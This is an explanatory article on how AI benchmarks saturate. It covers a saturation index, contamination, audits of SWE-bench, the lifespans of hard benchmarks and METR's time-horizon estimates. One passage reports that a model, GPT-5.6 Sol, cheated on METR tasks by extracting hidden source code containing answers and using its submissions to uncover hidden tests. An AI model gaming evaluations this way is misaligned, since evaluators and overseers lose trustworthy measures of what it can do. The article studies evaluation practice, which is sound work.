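# Why AI evaluators replace solved tests with harder real-world tasks, and what their published results then show

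## What does it mean for an AI benchmark to be saturated?

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. The tasks may be exam questions, programming problems or longer jobs that a model does with software tools, and the score is usually the share the model gets right. AI companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and governments and safety researchers use the scores to judge what it can do. On most benchmarks, the best models eventually all score near the maximum, which researchers call saturation. Evaluators then turn to harder tasks, which in recent years have come closer to real work. But people use "saturated" for several different situations, and whether a benchmark needs replacing depends on which one they mean.

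### How a benchmark produces a score

Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI progress, describes a very small benchmark in *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026). The institute's staff ordered a piece of IKEA furniture, laid out and labelled the parts, and gave AI models the instruction manual. For each part, the models had to name the step in which it is first used. The best models scored around 40%.

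Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines a task as a single test with fixed inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at it. A grader is the logic that scores some aspect of the attempt. It may compare an answer with a key, run software tests on a program, or use another model to judge the output. Because a model's output varies between runs, engineers run several trials of each task. Graders can be wrong, and Anthropic describes a model that failed a test as written even though it had found a better solution for the user.

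The harness is the software that gives a model its tools, memory and instructions during a test, and its defects affect the score. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case from an Anthropic engineer in which a newer model seemed to have improved at database work. The model had started capping the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a fault in the harness. When the engineer repaired the fault, much of the improvement disappeared. This is one anecdote on a software vendor's blog, but it is a good reason not to assume that a two-point gain reflects greater ability.

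Scores also depend on elicitation, meaning evaluators' efforts to get a model's best performance. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by Epoch AI and METR (a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do), a model has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, without seeing the source code. Tom Adamczewski, its main developer, said in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that the best systems had not finished the hardest programs, of roughly a hundred thousand lines, in runs of up to a billion tokens (the fragments of text that models process). His best guess was that more tokens would be enough, but he was very uncertain. Failure on a limited budget is fairly weak evidence that a model cannot do a task.

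A human baseline is the measured performance or working time of people on the same tasks, and good ones are scarce. For the furniture test, Epoch AI had only light experiments, which suggested that people finish in well under half an hour. Baselines quickly become more expensive as tasks get longer. In *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity estimated that two baselines for each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and easily cost over a million dollars.

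### Ranking models and bounding their ability

Evaluators use the resulting score in two ways. The first is to rank models, which works only while scores differ by more than noise. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* places models and benchmarks on a common scale of capability and difficulty. Once a model's capability is far above a benchmark's difficulty, its score stays at or near 100%, and further gains in capability don't measurably change it.

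The second use is to set an upper bound, a level of ability that a test shows a model does not exceed, which is possible only if the model fails some tasks. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of METR's test suite, where a mix of easy tasks that a model solves and hard tasks that it fails gives both a lower and an upper bound on its capability. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, solved some of the hardest tasks, which made its upper bound hard to estimate. According to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI justify releasing a model partly by pointing to upper bounds on the risk it poses.

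A benchmark's headroom is the part that the best models still fail, which was about 60% on the furniture test in May 2026. A benchmark can stop ranking models but still put an upper bound on their abilities. If five models all score 40%, nobody can rank them, but an evaluator can still point to the many tasks they fail. If all five score 99%, the benchmark no longer provides an upper bound either.

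Both uses assume construct validity, the degree to which a score reflects the ability it is meant to measure. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is known as a test of "PhD-level science", but a model can do well on it without being able to do a doctoral researcher's work. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, offered a narrow defence, that models with high GPQA scores do generalise to answering questions like those in GPQA. If so, the score is valid, but for a smaller ability than the label implies. *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions* notes that many benchmarks, especially "reasoning" benchmarks, don't measure what they claim to, some of them because their tasks demand skills outside the stated focus.

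### Saturation, stagnation and mastery

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are statistically alike and near the benchmark's ceiling, as far as anyone can infer that ceiling from results. The rest of this discussion uses that definition. If the top scores are alike but not near the ceiling, the benchmark is stagnant, and better models or better ways of testing them may yet separate the scores. In slides for the ICML machine-learning conference, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) give the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, as an example of stagnation that can end after an architectural breakthrough.

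It is often hard to tell whether a benchmark has been solved or progress on it has stalled. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues list three reasons why a curve of best scores goes flat: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or the scores have hit its ceiling. They explain that the ceiling may be below 100%, because even a perfect model will lose marks if some answers in the key are wrong. A plateau at 93% could therefore mean that the test is solved but its key is faulty, or that the test is unsolved. Akhtar and colleagues concede that reliable estimates of ceilings and noise are rarely available, and that the distinction is difficult to draw in practice.

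Akhtar and colleagues leave human-level performance out of their definition of saturation, partly because human baselines are often missing or inconsistent, and partly because a benchmark can still distinguish between models after they pass the human baseline. AlgoTune, for example, is an optimisation benchmark that measures how much an AI system can speed up numerical programs. Epoch AI sees no need to call such a benchmark saturated when a model reaches the human baseline, since faster programs are always possible.

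Models can saturate a benchmark without mastering the task. In May 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro still regularly failed one question in GSM8K, a 2021 set of school-level word problems, although Epoch AI adds that it is something of a trick question and that people get it wrong too. A more serious problem is that models can score well for the wrong reasons. Ott and colleagues describe language benchmarks on which systems beat the human score by recognising quirks of the test set, an ability that did not carry over to other data. Akhtar and Reuel consider saturation of a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it creates false confidence that a question about capability has been settled. If the benchmark is sound, saturation can simply be good news about the models. Burnham sees value even in a benchmark that is saturated on release, because it puts a number on what had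 been a vague impression of progress.

Saturation also depends on the models being tested, so a test that can't rank the leading models may still be useful for comparing others. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models (2026)* reports that developers of frontier models such as GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 publish no scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice knowledge test, or MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, while Indian models get their strongest results on these two tests. The missing scores are weak evidence of saturation on their own, since a developer can leave out a benchmark because of cost or marketing.

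### The saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation with an index between 0 and 1, which they compute from public leaderboards.

1. Take the score of the best model, s₁, and of the fifth-best, s₅, as proportions, together with the number of test questions, n.
2. Shrink n to an effective sample size m = n^0.5, the square root of n. (The exponent can be anything from 0 to 1; 0.5 is the default.)
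3. Compute the standard error of the gap, which is the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / m].
4. Divide the gap by it: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
5. The index is exp(−R²).

If the first and fifth models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap grows, the index drops towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation low from 0.01 up to 0.3, high from 0.7 up to 0.9, and very high at 0.9 or more.

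Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions, the best model scores 92% (368 right) and the fifth-best scores 88% (352 right). The effective sample size is 20. The two variance terms are 0.0736 and 0.1056, so the standard error is √(0.1792 / 20), about 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points. The gap of four points gives R ≈ 0.42 and an index of about 0.84, which is high saturation. If the sample size is instead taken as all 400 questions, the same answers give a standard error of about 0.021, an R of 1.89 and an index of about 0.03, which is low saturation.

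The index's low value, which puts the benchmark in the low bin, is also odd because the models are still statistically alike, and that is the first condition for saturation. By the usual 95% criterion, a gap is statistically significant when R exceeds 1.96, and here R is 1.89. One more wrong answer from the fifth model would make the gap significant, but with an effective sample of 20, that model would have to fall to about 68%. The label depends at least as much on the exponent as on the models.

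Akhtar and colleagues shrink the sample to keep the index from depending too strongly on test size, and their examples suggest why they might want to. The last column below shows the same calculation with every question counted.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap, first to fifth (points) | Index, default | Index, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
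| LiveBench (mixed tasks, regularly updated) | 1,000 | 1.1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written questions) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

The five best models on MATH-500 score between 98.2% and 99.2%. By any everyday standard the test is solved, so an index of 0.14 would be a strange result. The full question count also overstates the precision of leaderboards, which mix results from different prompts and grading set-ups, so some discount is reasonable. But taking the square root of the count is a very heavy discount, because halving the standard error would then require sixteen times as many questions.

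The definition requires scores to be both close together and near the ceiling, but the formula measures only how close together they are, whatever exponent is chosen. If five models score between 4% and 5% on a 400-question test, the index is 0.98, exactly what it would be if they scored between 95% and 96%, because s(1 − s) has the same value for s and 1 − s. Akhtar and colleagues use the highest observed score as their stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading model is always at the ceiling. They warn against reading a cluster of low scores as a solved task. They describe LiveBench, with an index of 0.99 and top scores around 79%, as a likely case of stagnation, but still count it among the 29 of 60 benchmarks they class as highly saturated.

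Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, applied the same index to tests of code, mathematics, question answering and writing. The mathematics benchmarks with a high index all had near-perfect top scores. Most of the writing benchmarks had top scores well below the maximum, yet all but one showed high saturation. Natural Questions and QuAC, two question-answering sets with more ambiguous items, also showed high saturation. Majumdar takes this as a sign that some tasks have real ceilings below 100%. In his theory, every task has a reliability ceiling, the fraction of the uncertainty about the right output that the input can resolve. When the right output depends on a reader's taste, the input cannot resolve all of that uncertainty, so no model can reach 100%. That may be correct for creative writing, but the index would be just as high if today's models shared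 a weakness that later models will overcome.

The index measures how far a benchmark has lost its ability to rank models. If five models all score 5%, the benchmark can't rank them, but each still has 95% of it left to gain, so it is no less useful to an evaluator who needs an upper bound on ability. For that evaluator, the raw score and the failed tasks matter more than the index, because a failed question doesn't show a limit on a model's ability if its answer key is wrong or the model could solve it with a larger budget.

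## Why do benchmarks saturate, and how fast?

Benchmarks saturate partly because models get better at the kind of work the tasks represent. Scores can also bunch near the top because developers train models on similar tasks, test questions end up in the training data, or researchers spend years raising one score. A test with too few questions also stops separating the best models even while real differences between them remain. A leaderboard shows only the combined effect, so researchers have to infer the causes. There is less evidence on how fast benchmarks saturate than most discussions suggest.

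### Plateaus before ChatGPT

In 2022, Ott and colleagues gathered results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing from Papers With Code, then the largest archive of such results. They traced the record score on each benchmark over time and used a clustering algorithm to sort the curves by shape. Of 1,079 curves, 460 rose steadily, 378 came close to their highest value early and then hardly moved, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before jumping.

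About a third of the curves had therefore levelled off early, before ChatGPT existed. The study is a poor guide to how quickly a benchmark can saturate, because Ott and colleagues clustered only curves with at least five record scores spread over at least a year. This would have excluded any benchmark that models solved within a few months. Neglect was also common, since nearly half of the 3,765 benchmarks had results from fewer than three dates. More than a fifth of the curves jumped after a long flat stretch, so a plateau alone is weak evidence that a test is finished.

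### The study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues, who devised the saturation index, studied which benchmarks saturate. They reviewed 61 reports that large AI developers published between January 2022 and November 2025, which used 190 benchmarks in all. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had a current leaderboard, then added highly cited ones and some that filled gaps, such as multilingual tests, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded each benchmark's age, size, format and other properties, and a second person reviewed every entry.

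By the index, 29 of the 60 benchmarks show high or very high saturation, including 14 in the very high group. This count depends heavily on the settings. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of test questions instead of its square root, only 11 of the 60 kept the same label, though most of the others moved to a neighbouring one. The ranking changed little (rank correlation 0.92), so the study is more reliable on which benchmarks are more saturated than on how many are highly saturated.

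Older benchmarks are somewhat more saturated. Saturation is high or very high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than 24 months old and 54.5% of those over 60 months old, a trend that Akhtar and colleagues describe as modest and not statistically significant. With 60 benchmarks in three age groups, the 12-point gap amounts to two or three benchmarks. The sample may also understate the effect of age, because developers tend to stop reporting tests that every model passes, and some of the most saturated old benchmarks probably never qualified for the sample.

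Age and the number of test questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation when Akhtar and colleagues put all the properties into one regression. They attribute the effect of age to exposure, meaning that developers keep optimising against a fixed target. But older benchmarks have also faced more generations of better models. The data can't separate the two explanations, and Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't identify the cause.

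The effect of size is partly built into the index, which is lower for a longer test with the same scores. In the earlier example, lengthening the test from 400 to 1,600 questions without changing the scores would lower the index from 0.84 to about 0.70. Longer tests do resolve smaller differences, but some correlation between size and this index would appear even if the gaps between models had nothing to do with test length.

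Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between benchmarks with public questions and those with private ones, and they advise designers not to rely on secrecy alone. But they had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones. If four benchmarks were drawn at random from the 60, there would be about a 6% chance that none was saturated. So even if all four private benchmarks had been unsaturated, a simple count would not have reached the usual 5% threshold for significance. Whether privacy helps matters more now because Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, uses private tests for five of the nine in its current index, according to its methodology page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

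Several other features expected to protect benchmarks from saturation also made no detectable difference. Tests with open-ended answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice and other closed formats. Multilingual benchmarks looked more resistant than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Expert-written benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age, and Akhtar and colleagues gave ARC-AGI as one that had remained unsaturated despite long exposure. But by November 2026, five models were tied at 98.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, according to *Results*, the score table of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test. That score would give an index of 1, the maximum.

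### Better models or better preparation

On Epoch AI's podcast, Greg Burnham attributed much of the recent saturation to sudden jumps in ability. Around the time of GPT-4, models became able to do most of the easier question-answering and language tests. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, then saturated several mathematics benchmarks. Coding agents have since started to work reliably, and programming tests that their designers thought were hard have turned out solvable.

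MirrorCode, the benchmark in which a model rebuilds a program without seeing its source code, is evidence for this view. Its main developer, Tom Adamczewski, said that models had already solved many of his early tasks before he released any. The hardest task they had definitely completed was rebuilding a converter for Markdown, a simple text format. The original converter has about 16,000 lines of code. Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer without AI help would need several weeks, but called the guess extremely speculative. AI developers could not have trained on unreleased tasks, but some of the original programs are public, and their source code could well be in the training data.

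Training on similar tasks is harder to rule out. ARC Prize runs a contest in which entrants' programs solve ARC-AGI-2 puzzles from a private set. The winner scored 24.03% in 2025, and the best entry a year later scored 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) on the news site Paktechstan. If the puzzles stayed private, memorised answers can't explain much of that rise. But entrants know the format, and they can practise on similar public puzzles and write software for them. The Decoder describes one such solver, from the company Poetiq, which directs a language model to write code for each puzzle, checks and repairs the code, and combines several runs. One observer objected that the method is specific to ARC-AGI and may not transfer to real applications. Poetiq replied that the solver is specialised but the broader system behind it is designed for general use. A high score on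 ARC-AGI-2 is consistent with either view, so it can't settle the disagreement.

Saturation may also be partly due to whole research communities optimising for the same few benchmarks, though a strong effect looks unlikely. Ott and colleagues warned that, near saturation, progress comes increasingly from fitting a benchmark's quirks. They found that the most popular 10% of language datasets appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. If this were the main cause of saturation, popular benchmarks should be more saturated than obscure ones of the same age. After allowing for age, Akhtar and colleagues found that saturation had a correlation of 0.22 with citations and 0.05 with appearances in developers' reports, neither of which was significant. Their sample of 60 benchmarks is too small to detect a correlation much below 0.25, so a modest effect remains possible.

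### Contamination

Contamination is the presence of test tasks or their answers in a model's training data. Evaluators can look for it by writing new questions that closely match the old ones and checking whether scores drop. Scale AI did this for GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, with a new set called GSM1K. According to Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, some leading models did about as well on the new problems as on the old ones. Certain versions of the Phi and Mistral models dropped more, and the size of the drop correlated with statistical signs that a model had trained on the old problems. This suggests that the best models could do school mathematics, while contamination inflated the scores of some others.

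Someone with access to a model's training data can check for contamination by searching it for test questions, but AI companies rarely give outsiders that access. Other methods measure the probability a model assigns to a question's exact wording, and they are less reliable when the training data contains a paraphrase. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that a finding of no contamination applies only to the method and level of access used. That finding can also go out of date, because the benchmark may end up in later training data.

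### Tests that are too small or too coarse

Some benchmarks can no longer rank models because they have too few tasks. If two models both score around 80%, a gap of a little over two points is statistically significant on a test of 2,500 questions, but the gap has to be almost 14 points on a test of 66 tasks. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which has 66 tasks that a model does through a computer's command line, counts for 10% of Artificial Analysis' current index. Repeated runs and task-by-task comparisons reduce the required gap somewhat, but it will still be hard to separate moderately different models with a test of that size.

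The scoring rule can also hide differences between models. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 simple questions, grouped into families of four closely related ones. The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single attempt, but between 80.5% and 92.4% when they had to be consistently right across repeated attempts and related questions. The questions were no harder, so at least some of the apparent saturation came from counting one correct answer as success. The lenient score is better for finding out whether a model can ever do a task, but the stricter one is more useful to someone who has to rely on the model every day.

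### The audits of SWE-bench

In practice, benchmarks saturate for several reasons at once, and the best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in August 2024. Each task comes from a real problem report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. It passes if the change satisfies software tests that are not given to the model. OpenAI had already tried to remove bad tasks by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems from the original 2023 SWE-bench.

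Progress then slowed, and over six months the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) examines whether the models were to blame for the remaining failures. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

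In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were so strict that they rejected correct solutions. One test fails any program that lacks a function with a particular name, which the task description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For one of these tasks, the tests cover three problems but the description covers only one, so models often fixed the described problem and still failed. Another 5.1% of the tasks had other faults.

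The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them legitimately, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%. The plateau was therefore probably due in large part to faults in the test. The audit covered only tasks that were difficult for o3, so its results don't establish whether the other 362 are sound.

Contamination was meanwhile pushing scores up. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, the tests required an option that the description didn't ask for, and the model's reasoning referred to the software release that had introduced that option. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for up to 15 turns per task. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for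 some tasks. In one example, Google's model needed only the task's ID number.

GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked its questions, so it could have given hints, although OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model had memorised. The evidence that contamination happened is therefore convincing, but it doesn't show how many points contamination added. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

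OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. After AI agents investigated these under human supervision, OpenAI classed 200 as broken. A separate group of engineers, five to a task, put the number at 249. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

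The best score, 80.3%, means 587 passes. By the lower count only 531 tasks are sound, so the leading model must have passed at least 56 broken ones. Some broken tasks are easy to pass because their tests check too little, but the lower count includes only about 30 of those. To pass the others, the model must have guessed unstated requirements or already known them. OpenAI's earlier probe had found some contamination in SWE-bench Pro, though less than in the older benchmark.

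### How long four hard benchmarks lasted

Four other benchmarks were designed to stay difficult, and their histories are reasonably clear. The lifespans below are approximate, partly because people used different signs to decide that a benchmark was finished.

| Benchmark | Release | On the way | Latest position | Lifespan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | Late 2023 | Large jump with OpenAI's o1, late 2024 | Clearly saturated by May 2026 | About 24 months |
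| Humanity's Last Exam (expert-written questions) | January 2025 | 11.4 points between first and fifth models in Akhtar and colleagues' data | A legacy test at Artificial Analysis by autumn 2026 | About 21 months to replacement |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | March 2025 | 37.6% in December 2025 | 95.8% in November 2026 | About 20 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | July 2025 | About 5% at release | 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected set | About 14 months |

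Burnham dates the saturation of GPQA to the winter of 2025, two years after its release, and Epoch AI called it clearly saturated the following May. Burnham attributes how long it lasted to the effort that went into it. Several experts reviewed each question and tried the questions from other fields, which confirmed that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. Scores jumped when o1 came out, but GPQA still had room for improvement when some mathematics benchmarks did not.

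The evidence that Humanity's Last Exam is saturated is weaker. Artificial Analysis, a leading evaluator, has moved it to a list of legacy tests and now uses a 1,000-question set called HLE-Diamond. That change doesn't show that the top models had become indistinguishable on the original exam, which was among the less saturated benchmarks in Akhtar and colleagues' data.

Scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose very fast. In December 2025, the best commercial model ARC Prize had verified, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 37.6% at $2.20 per puzzle. Eleven months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% at $0.50 per puzzle, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The higher score therefore did not come from spending more on each puzzle. Four other models from October and November 2026 scored between 91.3% and 94.2%, so the test now does little to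 rank the leading models. It still separates weaker models, and one from the same two months scored 1.9%.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest part of a mathematics benchmark from Epoch AI. The technology outlet QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that the best score was about 5% at release and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026, after which Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. The first score is on the original 50 problems, and the second is on the 43 in Epoch AI's corrected version of June 2026. Epoch AI fixed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, and if some of those errors caused graders to reject right answers, the early scores were too low. This could explain part of the rise, but surely not most of it.

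### Are lifespans getting shorter?

Many people who work on AI evaluation believe that benchmarks are saturating faster. The host of Epoch AI's podcast told his guests that most benchmarks now saturate within months, and really good ones last a year or two. In order of release, the four benchmarks above lasted 24, 21, 20 and 14 months, which seems to support this view.

The pattern is much weaker than it looks, because a benchmark released in July 2025 could not have lasted more than 17 months by December 2026, however well designed it was. Recent benchmarks that are still holding up have no end date yet, so a list of completed lifespans leaves them out, and its newest entries will always be short. The end points also differ. One is Burnham's judgement, another is a company's decision to use a different test, and the others are based on scores. OpenAI stopped recommending SWE-bench Pro after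 about five months, but because of faulty tasks rather than saturation.

The larger studies can't settle the question either. Ott and colleagues left out benchmarks with less than a year of record scores, which would show how common very short lifespans used to be. Akhtar and colleagues' single snapshot of benchmarks of different ages shows that many young ones are already saturated, but nobody has a comparable snapshot from five or ten years ago.

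Ulurmak and Kurban write that whether benchmarks' useful lifetimes are getting systematically shorter "remains an empirical question". To answer it, they say, researchers would need to define in advance what makes a benchmark useful for telling models apart, then collect dated score histories with uncertainty estimates. They decline to estimate a typical lifespan. The uncertainty estimates will be especially hard to find for older work. A review they cite found that only 16% of 445 benchmark papers used such estimates or any statistical test to compare results.

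Several of the hardest tests of recent years probably lasted between one and two years. Lifespans may be falling, but nobody has measured this properly. One reason to expect it is that models keep improving while people build the test, and longer tasks generally take longer to build. A benchmark that takes six months to make loses six months of its useful life before anyone can use it. Burnham advises trying a few of the hardest planned tasks on current models first, and starting a different project if the models can already do them.

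## What does an evaluator lose when models solve its hardest tasks?

When a model solves an evaluator's hardest tasks, the evaluator knows the model can do at least that much but can no longer put an upper limit on its ability. The nonprofit METR ran into this problem in 2026 with the time horizon, probably the best-known measure of AI ability. Between February and June, its figures for the leading models went from very uncertain to unusable. METR published enough detail to show how the measure failed and why longer tasks take so long to build.

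### How METR estimates a time horizon

A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It measures how difficult the tasks are, and a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result.

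For most tasks, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the work as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the model. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. If nobody has finished a task, a researcher estimates its length.

The model then attempts each task several times, and each attempt either passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results in which the chance of success, p, falls as tasks get longer:

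p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the human time for the task. METR fits h and β separately to each model's results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, a March 2026 METR note implies an h of about 12 hours and a β of about 0.6. With those values, the predicted success rate is 91% on 15-minute tasks, 82% on one-hour tasks, 50% at 12 hours and 37% at 30 hours.

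The curve averages over very different tasks. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR also warns that the human times are for people new to the project, and that models do worse on messier tasks than on these.

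### Why the estimate needs failures

If a model passes every task, raising h in the formula raises the predicted chance of every success, so a larger h always fits better. The results show that the horizon is long but put no upper limit on it. A single failure on a long task can give the fit a best value, but that value then depends heavily on that one task.

Some of the tasks also have to be well beyond the model. The longest in METR's suite take people about 30 hours, and by the curve above, Opus 4.6 would succeed on more than a third of tasks that long. METR therefore had no tasks long enough that the model would almost always fail, and had to infer the right-hand side of the curve largely from its slope. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, by METR researcher Lawrence Chan, estimates that the best models of early 2026 could reliably do all but about a dozen tasks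 in the suite.

When models saturate an ordinary benchmark, their scores bunch together near the ceiling. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the confidence intervals on METR's measure become very wide instead. For Opus 4.6, the estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate, which was then about 14.5 hours, to something like 8 or 20.

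### How the suite ran out

According to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025), most of the tasks behind the original estimates took contractors eight hours or less, and frontier models could already complete many of them. By then, METR was building longer tasks.

In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. The extra tasks lowered the top of Claude Opus 4.5's confidence interval from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But estimates for unchanged models also shifted. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, and that of one GPT-4 version fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. METR attributes such shifts mainly to the change of tasks and to random variation between runs.

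METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, already describes the enlarged suite as nearly saturated. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays an article in The Decoder. In May, METR published a horizon of "at least 16 hours" for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, and added a notice to its chart that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

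The intervals for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 overlap almost completely. But both models faced the same suite, and an unusually easy selection of tasks would raise both estimates, so the overlap understates how confident METR can be about which model is better. METR could not say how much better, or how far above 16 hours the newer model's horizon was.

METR (2026) also found cheating when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task rules out. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to uncover the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

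| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

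METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which treats misconduct as inability. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to do it honestly, so the rule may underestimate its ability. Counting the same attempts as successes probably overestimates it. Discarding them left METR without data for several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the resulting interval was 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

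METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This conclusion may well be right, but a trend is poor evidence that a particular model has not departed from it, and OpenAI supplied the other scores for its own model. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the published text. METR says it changed no conclusions as a result, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

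### How much depends on the analysis

As models solved more of the suite, METR's estimates also became more sensitive to the choice of statistical method. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting penalty that had mistakenly made all the curves too shallow, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. In the March note, a METR researcher then tried other reasonable ways to analyse the same data. The estimates changed most for Opus 4.6, the model closest at the time to the limit of what the suite could measure.

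| Analysis | Opus 4.6's 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes treated as passed | About 9 h |
| Adjusted for errors in the human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for errors in the human times | 5 h 20 min |

Counterintuitively, the horizon gets shorter when the model receives extra passes on easy tasks. Opus 4.6 occasionally fails tasks that should be trivial for it, and the standard formula gives such failures an extremely low probability for a strong model. Fitting them requires a shallower curve, which crosses 50% at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve is steeper and crosses 50% at a shorter task length. The researcher took this as a sign that the standard curve overstates what models can do on long tasks and understates how reliable they are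 on short ones.

About 15% of the tasks are public, and leaving them out changed most models' horizons by 5–10%. Opus 4.6's horizon fell by 40%, almost entirely because of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The researcher suspects that the drop reflects how far a handful of tasks can move the estimate, rather than contamination. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks by METR found no sign that the model had memorised them.

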